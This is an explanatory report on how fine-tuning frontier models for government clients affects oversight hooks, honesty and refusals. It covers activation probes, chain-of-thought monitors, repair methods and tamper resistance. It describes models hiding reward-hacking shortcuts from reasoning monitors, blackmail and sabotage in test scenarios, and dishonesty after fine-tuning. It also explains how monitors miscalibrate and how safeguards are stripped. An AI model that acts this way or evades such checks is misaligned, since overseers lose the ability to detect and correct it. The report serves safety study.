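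Conversely, Betley's jailbroken GPT-4o had lost many of its refusals but was more honest than the insecure-code model. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned speech-input models on harmless recordings. Harmful compliance rose from 4.6% to 87.1% in the worst case, when the recordings were chosen for their similarity to harmful requests. The models still recognised harm internally, as Guo and colleagues inferred for text models. The team did not test honesty.

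A single test of general misalignment cannot safely replace an honesty test either. When Domingues and colleagues trained their eight models on wrong maths, Betley's eight questions detected no misalignment, although deception had risen by 0.31. Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning had damaged a model's alignment or truthfulness in 15 cases, but had damaged both in only five of them.

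## Which oversight hooks remain in a government deployment?

Tests before deployment can miss that a model has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse, or that it has become dishonest, so people also need ways to notice and correct problems once a government version is in use. Some of these oversight hooks are in the model's weights, some in the surrounding software and some in an organisation, and their location determines which kind of customisation can remove them.

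| Oversight hook | Where it sits | What can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Software | A new host that keeps no logs; contract terms that deny access to them |
| Runtime filters | Software | Looser settings; a host that leaves them out |
| Human review | Organisation | Contract terms; too few reviewers |
| Readable reasoning | Mostly weights | Fine-tuning; a new model design |
| Internal-activity monitors | Software that depends on the weights | Fine-tuning; a host that gives no access to the activity |
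| Power to stop or update | Organisation and software, partly weights | Handing the model to someone else to run; fine-tuning, if the model learns to work around interruptions |

Fine-tuning does not affect usage logs, because the software that runs the model writes them. If the model acts as an agent, the logs need to cover its actions, such as opening files, as well as prompts and answers.

Fine-tuning a model does not affect a filter that checks only prompts, but it may make a filter that checks answers less reliable. A tuned model might write in military abbreviations that the filter's developers never tested, and the filter could then miss harmful answers or block harmless ones.

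Human review can mean approving an action before the model takes it, or reading a sample of conversations afterwards. A heavy workload can make review worthless even if the contract requires it. A ministry officer who had to approve 500 of the model's summaries a day would have about a minute for each.

### Claude Gov and OpenAI's classified deployment

The two best-documented arrangements differ on almost every oversight hook. The table's facts about Claude Gov come from the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and those about OpenAI come from the company's own announcement.

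| | Claude Gov at the Department of War | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Anthropic cannot see them | OpenAI does not say who can read them |
| Filters | A monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, in the cloud only |
| Developer's staff | They respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help the client, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
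| Limits on use | Purely contractual | Contractual, with filters meant to detect violations |
| Stopping the model | Anthropic cannot shut it down | OpenAI can end the contract if the client breaks it |

Anthropic cannot see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records, so the monitor is useful only if someone at the Department or one of its suppliers reads the scores and acts on them.

Most of the technical detail about Claude Gov comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government was accusing Anthropic of being able to sabotage a deployed model, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that it lacked access. The government had just as strong a reason to prove Ramasamy wrong, but it offered no evidence against him and even relied on his description of the Department's testing. The judge treated the facts as undisputed and decided the case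 without a trial, so they are well established, though they don't come from a technical inspection.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence. The company published it the day after reaching the agreement, so much of it describes plans. It quotes contract clauses on permitted uses, but none that guarantees that OpenAI controls the filters or that its staff have a role. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to present its safeguards as stronger than Anthropic's, and the account offers no outside confirmation.

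"In the loop" is also vague. It could mean that OpenAI's researchers approve certain actions, read samples of conversations or only advise on improvements. The announcement also says they will "help improve systems over time", which best fits an advisory role.

OpenAI says its classifiers will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. But a classifier can evaluate only the text it receives. A request to summarise someone's movements looks much the same whether the target is a foreign agent or an American citizen, unless the prompt specifies which.

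If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Department gave OpenAI the power to interfere with a model during an operation, although the Department had feared Anthropic having that same power. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters, and a change to one could block a lawful request at a bad moment. A developer that can intervene against misuse can also interfere with legitimate work, so a client must decide how much to trust the developer.

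### What an air gap hides from the developer

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to less secure networks. Militaries use such networks to protect secrets and block attackers, but the separation also prevents the developer from getting the evidence it would normally use to supervise a model.

With a commercial customer, the developer's filters can flag a suspicious conversation, its staff can investigate, and the company can close the account. Users also report wrong answers, which helps engineers find the fault. On an air-gapped network, flagged prompts and error reports stay inside, and secrecy rules would usually prevent anyone from carrying them out on a disk.

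eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) reports that in April 2026 more than 600 Google employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a classified contract. They feared that Google would be unable to monitor how the military used its models. Google signed the contract, which reportedly gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

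Separation also makes rare faults harder to spot. Suppose a model invents a source in one answer in 10,000. A developer with access to ten million answers a day could find a thousand examples daily. An agency whose analysts ask 2,000 questions a week would see the fault about once every five weeks, and might dismiss each case as a fluke.

Running the model in a cloud may not solve this, since companies' classified clouds for US agencies can also be air-gapped. OpenAI's cleared staff may therefore matter more than the cloud, because they could examine evidence inside the network that their uncleared colleagues would never see.

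A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, so isolation does not make it worse over time. Government testers need to repeat their tests mainly when a new model arrives or when people start using the existing one for different work.

The Department already does some of the developer's job, since it tests each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it. But these tests don't monitor how people use the model afterwards.

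The unit that uses the model is a natural choice to watch for malfunctions, since it wants correct answers and knows the subject. It could help the developer by writing an unclassified prompt that reproduces the fault. Misuse is harder to police because the unit itself may be responsible. Someone outside its chain of command, such as the department's inspector general, would need to read the logs. The congressional committees that oversee US intelligence agencies could also demand reports from them. These bodies have the legal authority, but they would need engineers who understand the monitoring data. Evaluators from outside government could supply some of that expertise if they had clearances.

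### Readable reasoning after training

Some hooks can fail even if nobody changes the software or the contract. One is readable reasoning, which a person or another model can check for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that checking this reasoning can detect cheating on programming tasks far better than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. The monitor can be the weaker model, as when GPT-4o monitored the reasoning model o3-mini.

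*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the paper.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), later gave an example of that fragility. It came from a training run whose grading process could see the model's written reasoning and so put pressure on it. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the evidence is not about Gemini 4 Argon itself or a Government version.

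Over the course of the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the model would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end, roughly four times as many. Someone who only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

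In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Even at the end, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so the reasoning still had some value as evidence.

A government client could put similar pressure on its model's reasoning. If analysts rated whole responses, including the reasoning, they might give low scores to responses with passages that sounded improper or unsure. The model could then learn to leave out those passages without changing the behaviour behind them.

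The ministry's training set carries different risks because it contains questions and answers but no reasoning. Training on it might teach the model to skip its reasoning, or to write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. Both risks are inferences, as no one appears to have published an experiment testing them on a government version.

A new model design can also weaken this hook before anyone customises the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which allows reasoning outside the usual sequential process. An agency that upgraded to such a model might have less reasoning to read, even if its contract guaranteed access to every log.

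### Internal-activity monitors after fine-tuning

Another kind of monitor reads the model's internal activity, so it does not rely on what the model writes. The simplest version is a linear probe. For a prompt x, it takes the numbers a(x) that one layer of the model produces and calculates a score:

s(x) = w · a(x) + b.

The probe raises an alarm if s(x) is at or above a threshold T. Engineers choose w and b using examples of harmful and harmless prompts. They might then set T so that only 1% of harmless prompts cause an alarm. The probe is a small, separate piece of software, but its w fits the activity of one version of the model.

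Developers already use such monitors on General versions. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites research by Kramár and colleagues that informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) built probes on two small open models, changed the models and retested the original probes. Duan scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example, such as a harmful prompt, above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

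Fine-tuning lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In about 14% of cases the AUC fell below 0.70, where Duan considered the probe unusable. Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, caused a drop of 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases and made no probe unusable.

How often probes had a large drop also depended on what they detected. Across all the changes, including quantisation, 57% of the probes for personal information had a large drop, as did 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones with similar wording. An agency could therefore lose its privacy monitor while its other monitors still worked.

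Fine-tuning had usually moved the signal without destroying it. New probes trained on the changed models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired old probes without any new labels, in three steps:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and new models and record the activity in both.
2. Fit a mapping A that converts the new activity into something close to the old.
3. Apply the old probe to the converted activity, so that the score becomes w · A a′(x) + b, where a′(x) is the new model's activity.

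In a separate test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70.

Shire and Kim found much less damage to the ranking of prompts. They tested 16 public model updates in 18 comparisons, and the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The different results may reflect the choice of layer. Duan counted probes at six layers of each model, whereas Shire and Kim's main results used one selected layer. The updates also differed. Many of Shire and Kim's were a developer's own releases rather than fine-tunes on a client's data.

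Even so, the old thresholds often stopped working. The share of harmless prompts that triggered an alarm at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the ministry's analysts asked 2,000 harmless questions a day, that would mean about 300 false alarms instead of 20, and the reviewers would probably start to ignore the alarms.

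The AUC can miss this because it measures only the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross T. For scores that follow a bell curve, the false-alarm rate is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With T fixed, an increase in μ of about 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to raise the rate from 1% to 15%.

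Ordinary intelligence questions, such as an analyst's question about missile parts, may be especially likely to cause false alarms because they can sound harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base models to later models built from them. The probes were reusable as judged by AUC, but Shire and Kim note that, on one kind of successor, the probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

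A different probe design might reduce the problem. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that "global anchored" probes held up better than standard ones in Qwen models fine-tuned on refusal data. These probes describe a prompt by comparing the model's internal activity on it with the activity on a set of reference texts.

The threshold T is easy to correct. In the first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim reset it by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model, which brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting T does not show how many harmful prompts the monitor now catches. To measure that, a tester needs harmful prompts with reliable labels.

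On an air-gapped network, the client or the developer's cleared staff would have to do this work. Shire and Kim describe a related study in which resetting the threshold worked only if the harmless prompts came from the population used to validate it. Questions from the public would be a poor substitute for an intelligence agency's own prompts, which the developer may not be allowed to see.

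## How can a cooperating developer and client preserve alignment during fine-tuning?

Oversight hooks can show that fine-tuning has damaged a model, but they do not repair it. A developer and client who want to keep every property except the one they agreed to change can choose the training data more carefully, limit how much training changes the model, or repair the model afterwards. They can also leave the weights alone and change what approved users may ask for. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from open models with fewer than ten billion weights, although Anthropic has tested one approach on Claude. No one has published a test on a Government version.

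### Screening and scoring the client's data

The obvious precaution is to run the client's examples through a filter for harmful content. This catches openly dangerous material, but harmless examples can weaken refusals too, and the filter lets them through. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, instead score each example by what it would do to the weights:

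1. They tune one copy of the model towards safe behaviour and another towards harmful behaviour, and record how the weights moved in each case. This gives a safety direction s and a danger direction d.
2. For each training example, they calculate the weight change u that a single training step on it would cause.
3. They scale u, s and d to length 1 and calculate u · d − u · s, then add up the results for all the parts of the network that the training changes.

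Training on a high-scoring example pushes the model towards the harmful copy. The method requires two reference models and one gradient calculation per example. The scores carried over between model families and sizes, so a developer might be able to score a client's data on a small model before training a large one.

The same team tracked Qwen3-8B while training it on 5,000 everyday instructions. At first the weights moved quickly in the danger direction, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. A client that tested its model early in training could be reassured too soon. Saving copies throughout training and testing each one would be safer.

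Removing the riskiest examples gives only limited protection, since even the examples ranked safest did serious damage in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. This filtering would probably also take out the examples the ministry most needs, which are answers to questions that the General version refuses.

Screening has further limits if some data comes from a source neither party controls. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's and still made a small model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that bad examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden behaviour once a developer adds clean data of a similar kind, so inspecting each dataset separately can miss the problem.

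### Teaching reasons as well as rules

A developer can also add its own training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training a model on good actions with training it on the reasons for them in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a General version, and tested it in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

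| Extra training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses what to do. This data looked nothing like the test, yet it worked as well as a set 28 times its size. The quality of the explanations was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without this step the rate was 19%.

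This may have worked because a reason can apply to cases that no example covers. The ministry's training answers could likewise explain that a cleared analyst is studying past smuggling. The developer could add examples of requests that the model should still decline, with the reasons. No one has tested whether this would keep the change in refusals narrow.

It is also unclear how well such training survives a client's fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training was also meant to make the model harmless. Training on thousands of old intelligence reports would be a harder test. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Claude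 Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in a test that resembled its training scenarios, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A more expensive option is to train the model on descriptions of its intended behaviour before alignment training begins. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with synthetic documents that discuss a model's specification. Two models given the same alignment training afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. A developer could write such documents for a Government version, explaining what a cleared analyst may ask and why. But the developer would have to start again from the model as it was before alignment training and repeat every later step, which few clients could justify paying for.

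### Keeping the model close to the original

During fine-tuning, the simplest method is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the client's data, as was done for the medical model Aloe, or to replay some of the developer's original alignment data. This lengthens training somewhat, and someone has to supply the examples. If the client does the fine-tuning, the developer may have to share data it would rather keep private.

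The safety examples should resemble the client's real work. Dubiński and colleagues found that examples drawn from ordinary conversation can hide misalignment from standard tests without removing it. The ministry therefore has reason to write some of the examples as questions about intelligence reports, with the usual markings and abbreviations.

Another method adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. A typical objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

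L(θ) = L_client(θ) + λ · KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, and L_client measures how poorly the model reproduces the client's answers. p₀ and p_θ are the probabilities that the original and tuned models give to each possible next token on a chosen set of prompts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

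Suppose a change to the weights would lower L_client by 0.2 and raise the KL term by 0.1. With λ = 1, the total falls by 0.1, so training makes the change. With λ = 3, the total rises by 0.1, so training avoids it. Raising λ keeps more of the original behaviour, but the model learns less from the client. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very high λ the ministry would get back a model that still declines its questions.

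The penalty requires the original model's probabilities for the chosen prompts, which takes extra computation. It may also have to stay in place permanently. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Soligo and colleagues found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that a little further training without it let the misalignment spread. A client that updated its model every few months would need to apply the penalty each time. A related method, LDIFS, penalises changes in the model's internal activity instead of its output.

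A third approach restricts which changes training can make. SafeLoRA compares a safe version of the model with an unsafe one, then uses the difference to correct the client's update where it conflicts with safety. SaLoRA builds a fixed safety module from safety examples before the client's training starts. Both depend on separating the changes that matter for safety from those that teach the task. In earlier work, Ponkshe and colleagues could not separate the two cleanly.

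### Adapters and other repairs after training

If fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, the developer can try to restore them. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, built a reusable add-on that does this. They started with a safe model and a copy whose refusals they had slightly weakened, then trained a small LoRA add-on that made the copy answer harmful requests as the safe model did. They kept the add-on only in the layers that reacted most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. To repair a fine-tuned model, they attach the add-on and use a few examples to set its strength in each layer, which is a single number.

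Building the add-on took 3,000 safety examples, but the same add-on could then be used with every fine-tuned version of a model. The team tested it on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, each fine-tuned on four tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. On average, the models complied with 32.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 39.9% afterwards and 28.4% with the add-on. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%.

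The team also compared SafeGene with other methods on two of the models. SafeMERGE, the only one not yet described, merges a safety-trained add-on into selected layers. The table gives average harmful compliance on two sets of requests.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.4% | 43.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| With SafeLoRA | 40.6% | 52.2% |
| With SafeMERGE | 37.8% | 42.0% |
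| With SaLoRA | 36.8% | 41.2% |
| With SafeGene | 33.8% | 32.0% |

SafeGene did best, but its inventors ran the comparison and left the rival methods at their default settings. SaLoRA and SafeMERGE roughly restored both models' original alignment, which may be all a client needs.

Two AI judges both found that SafeGene clearly reduced harmful answers, but how often the models gave such answers is much less certain. For Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning, the main judge counted about 43% of answers to three sets of requests as harmful, while the second found only 80 harmful answers in a sample of 2,400, or about 3%. With SafeGene, the second judge found 11. The fine-tuning tasks also called for short classifications, whereas an intelligence analyst needs long written answers.

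Chhabra and colleagues repair a model without any further training. They take the refusal direction r from the original model and write it into the weights of the fine-tuned one. The effect on a layer's output h is

h′ = h + β r, where β = α · rᵀΠh.

The matrix Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests, and α sets the overall strength. β should be close to zero for an ordinary request, so the output should barely change. It is larger for a harmful request and pushes the model towards refusing.

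The original model's direction worked much better than the fine-tuned model's own. In a trial of a simpler version without Π, an automated attack succeeded 31% of the time against a medical Llama-2 model. Adding the original model's direction cut this to 4%, while adding the medical model's own cut it only to 25%. A client that might need such a repair should therefore make sure someone keeps a copy of the original model.

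In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) turned a similar idea into a patch that an operator can attach or remove. They scored each model on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests and general ability. Across eight public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, the average score for refusing harmful requests was 4.9 points below that of Meta's aligned version, and the patch raised it by 8.5 points with little effect on over-refusal or general ability. Not all eight are ordinary fine-tunes, since one is the base model from before alignment training and another had its refusals deliberately removed.

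The models derived from Qwen3-1.7B needed a different remedy. On average they were no worse at refusing harmful requests, but they were more likely than before to refuse harmless ones. The patch made them safer than the original model, and the trade-off between safety and both over-refusal and general ability was sharper than for Llama. A client should therefore find out what its fine-tuning has damaged before choosing a repair.

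The client can also repair the model's behaviour while it is running. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* uses a second, well-aligned model to steer the specialised model's internal activity when a request looks threatening, with safety gains of up to 22.2%. Earlier methods let the second model influence the choice of words directly, which could make the specialised model much less accurate. In one test, a maths model's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7%, largely because the guiding model made it keep writing after it had reached the correct answer. Steering the internal activity avoids this problem, but the client has to run a second model alongside its own.

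### The refusals that should stay removed

A repair that restores every refusal also restores the ones the client paid to remove. If the ministry's model refused exactly as it did before, harmful compliance would fall from 25% back to 5%, but over-refusal would rise from 3% back to 30%.

The repairs described above can barely tell the two kinds of refusal apart. SafeGene adjusts one number per layer, which strengthens or weakens the whole add-on in that layer regardless of the subject. The repair by Chhabra and colleagues acts most strongly on requests whose internal activity resembles that of harmful ones, and a question about moving missile parts across a border probably produces similar activity. They also aimed to improve refusals within a model's own field, and wrote new sets of unsafe legal and financial requests to measure this. A ministry that had asked for fewer refusals in its field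 would not want that result, though a law firm might.

Over-refusal tests may also miss the problem, because they normally use requests that are harmless for anyone to make. The ministry's questions are legitimate because of who is asking, so only a test that includes those questions would be useful.

The methods used during training allow more selective changes, because the developer chooses the examples. The developer could compute the KL penalty only on prompts where nothing should change, such as requests for phishing emails, and leave out questions about smuggling reports. It could also mix in closely matched pairs, such as a question about how a network moved missile parts last year, which the model answers, and a request for a plan to move some next month, which it declines. SafeGene's final adjustment includes a term that protects answers to harmless requests, so the developer could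 add the ministry's legitimate questions to those requests. These are inferences from how the methods work, and no one appears to have tested any of them on a client's agreed exceptions.

There is slight evidence that fine-tuning can make a model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. CyberXP Agent, a public cybersecurity fine-tune that Han and Takahashi tested, scored 16 points better than the aligned Llama model at not assisting cyberattacks and 10 points better at answering harmless requests. But it scored 10 points lower on general ability, so it may sometimes have failed to help with an attack because it was less competent.

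### Has anyone tested these methods on honesty?

The studies of SafeGene and the two refusal-direction repairs measured harmful compliance and general or task ability, and the two refusal-direction studies also measured over-refusal. None tested honesty. There is little reason to expect these repairs to improve honesty, because they are based on the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and a model that has picked up an overconfident house style shows it mostly on harmless questions.

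A KL penalty is more promising in this respect because it discourages any change in the model's responses to the chosen prompts, including how readily it answers "I don't know". If those prompts included questions with too little evidence for an answer, the penalty might preserve the original model's caution. This too is untested on a client's fine-tune.

The closest results concern general alignment training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving general ability. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that the study did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. There is a similar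 question about whether they would last through a client's fine-tuning.

Honesty also seems to respond to direct training. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* summarises research in which fine-tuning was the most effective way to make models more honest, and models that learned to report their own errors also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. The ministry could add similar examples to its training data, such as an answer in which the model says it read only nine of twelve attachments, but it would still need to measure whether they made the model more honest.

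### Changing permissions instead of weights

The surest way to avoid damage from fine-tuning is not to fine-tune. A developer can instead set up access tiers, in which verified users get looser filters, a system prompt that states their role, or permission for uses that the general policy forbids. This leaves the alignment training unchanged, and any monitor that reads the model's internal activity still fits the model. The operator can also give a permission to one team and withdraw it the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model behaves the same way for everyone with access.

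OpenAI's looser filters helped approved cybersecurity defenders with routine work, but OpenAI had to retrain the model to handle most advanced requests. Permissions thus work well when refusals come from a filter or a missing statement of context, and poorly when the model would refuse even an authorised user.

They also cannot teach the model anything new. If the ministry wanted the model to know its abbreviations and old cases, it could put the relevant reports into each prompt. That takes more computing for every question, and the reports must fit within the amount of text the model can read at once.

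A different design would let a developer change what a model knows without retraining it for each client. In 2026 Anthropic published research on confining a model's dual-use knowledge to separate modules that an operator can switch on or off. A verified agency could receive the model with the relevant module switched on. The developer would have to plan for this during pre-training, though, and a model with the knowledge may still refuse to share it.

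It would make sense for the ministry to try simpler changes before fine-tuning. The General version declined 60 of the 200 legitimate questions. If adding a verified role to the system prompt reduced that to 10, the ministry would have little reason to risk the side effects of fine-tuning. If the model still declined 50, fine-tuning would be easier to justify, and the ministry would already have a measured baseline for judging the new version.

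## Can safeguards withstand a client who sets out to remove them?

A client that wants to remove its model's safeguards will not mix refusal examples into its training data or repair the model afterwards. If it holds the weights, it can retrain the model however it likes, so the safeguards must be able to survive retraining, a property researchers call tamper resistance. Researchers have tested this on open models, mostly small ones, but no one appears to have published such a test on a government version.

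Such a client can get the weights in several ways. A developer may hand them over to run on the client's own machines. A contractor may start from an open-weight model, as EdgeRunner did when it edited away most of an OpenAI model's refusals of military questions. A spy could steal the weights of a government model, which would already refuse less than the General version, from a government network. A state could also compel a developer to hand over the weights. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed that one government was willing to consider compulsion, though the threat concerned the restrictions on Claude rather than custody of its weights.

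Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that whoever runs the weights can switch off any filter that came with them. The developer also cannot take back a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Removing safeguards is common. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reports about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people have tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

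### Rehearsing attacks and disrupting harmful answers

A developer can rehearse hostile fine-tuning before it releases a model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method of this kind called TAR. It repeats three steps:

1. Simulate an attacker who retrains the model to be harmful.
2. Measure how far the attack succeeded.
3. Adjust the original weights so that such an attack would succeed less, while keeping the model's ordinary abilities.

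Training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[L_attack(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_ordinary(θ).

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_attack is large when the attack has worked, E averages L_attack over several kinds of attack, and L_ordinary measures damage to harmless abilities. The two λs set the balance between resistance to attack and usefulness.

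With one choice of L_attack, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, which then recovered. Another choice, which pushed the attacked copy towards uncertainty, held up for the whole simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of training steps. But a developer can train against only the attacks it thinks of, and Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods has been trained against a narrow class of attacks.

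Circuit breakers instead disrupt the internal activity that leads to a harmful answer. The developer trains small add-ons to keep the model's activity the same on harmless requests, but to turn it at right angles to its original direction on harmful ones, so that later layers no longer receive the information they need to answer. If h(x) is the original activity on a request x and h′(x) is the new activity, the aims are h′(x) ≈ h(x) for harmless requests and h(x) · h′(x) ≈ 0 for harmful ones.

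Circuit breakers work well against hostile prompts but poorly against retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless text quickly made them ineffective, so a client could destroy this safeguard without meaning to.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

A model that never learned how to make a virus more dangerous cannot explain it from memory, even if someone removes all its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They filtered the training data to remove documents related to a set of harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

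Filtering did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on one form of the biology test. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the circuit-breaker methods could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied that information, as a government with its own weapons research could.

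Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the details:

- Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study, reduced accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore it.
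- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a stand-in and removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computing power to reach the same medical ability as the largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights. Developers could still teach the filtered models to refuse medical questions.
- OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight models, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Casper and colleagues cite research by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective in those models, the family that EdgeRunner built on.

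*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) retested two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*. After the same short retraining, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% on biology questions held back from the retraining, and the filtered model scored 45.3%. The team then repeated the test after a preparatory step that needed few resources and left the filtered model's answers unchanged. This time the filtered model scored 54.0% on the held-back questions and matched the unfiltered model on the questions used in retraining.

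Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. With only three runs per model and a short training period, the evidence supports a more limited conclusion, since the filtered model was still six points behind on new questions. But they also proved that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They constructed a simple model that contained no information about the removed subject yet recovered it in one step. How fast a model relearns depends on how training changes its weights as well as on the information it already contains.

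A developer can go further and suppress the knowledge during pre-training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them. A model with one billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. Even so, two million tokens is about fifteen long books, which a determined client could easily collect. It is also unclear whether the advantage would hold after the kind of preparation that Rosati and colleagues used.

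### When a defence client needs the missing knowledge

A laboratory that develops defences against biological weapons would have little use for a model that knows nothing about these weapons. If the developer trains the knowledge back in, that copy loses the protection that filtering gave it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge in a database that only trusted users can reach. An attacker can exploit the model's ability to use documents it has never seen, but here that ability helps the trusted users. This approach suits a model on the developer's servers, where the developer controls who can open the database.

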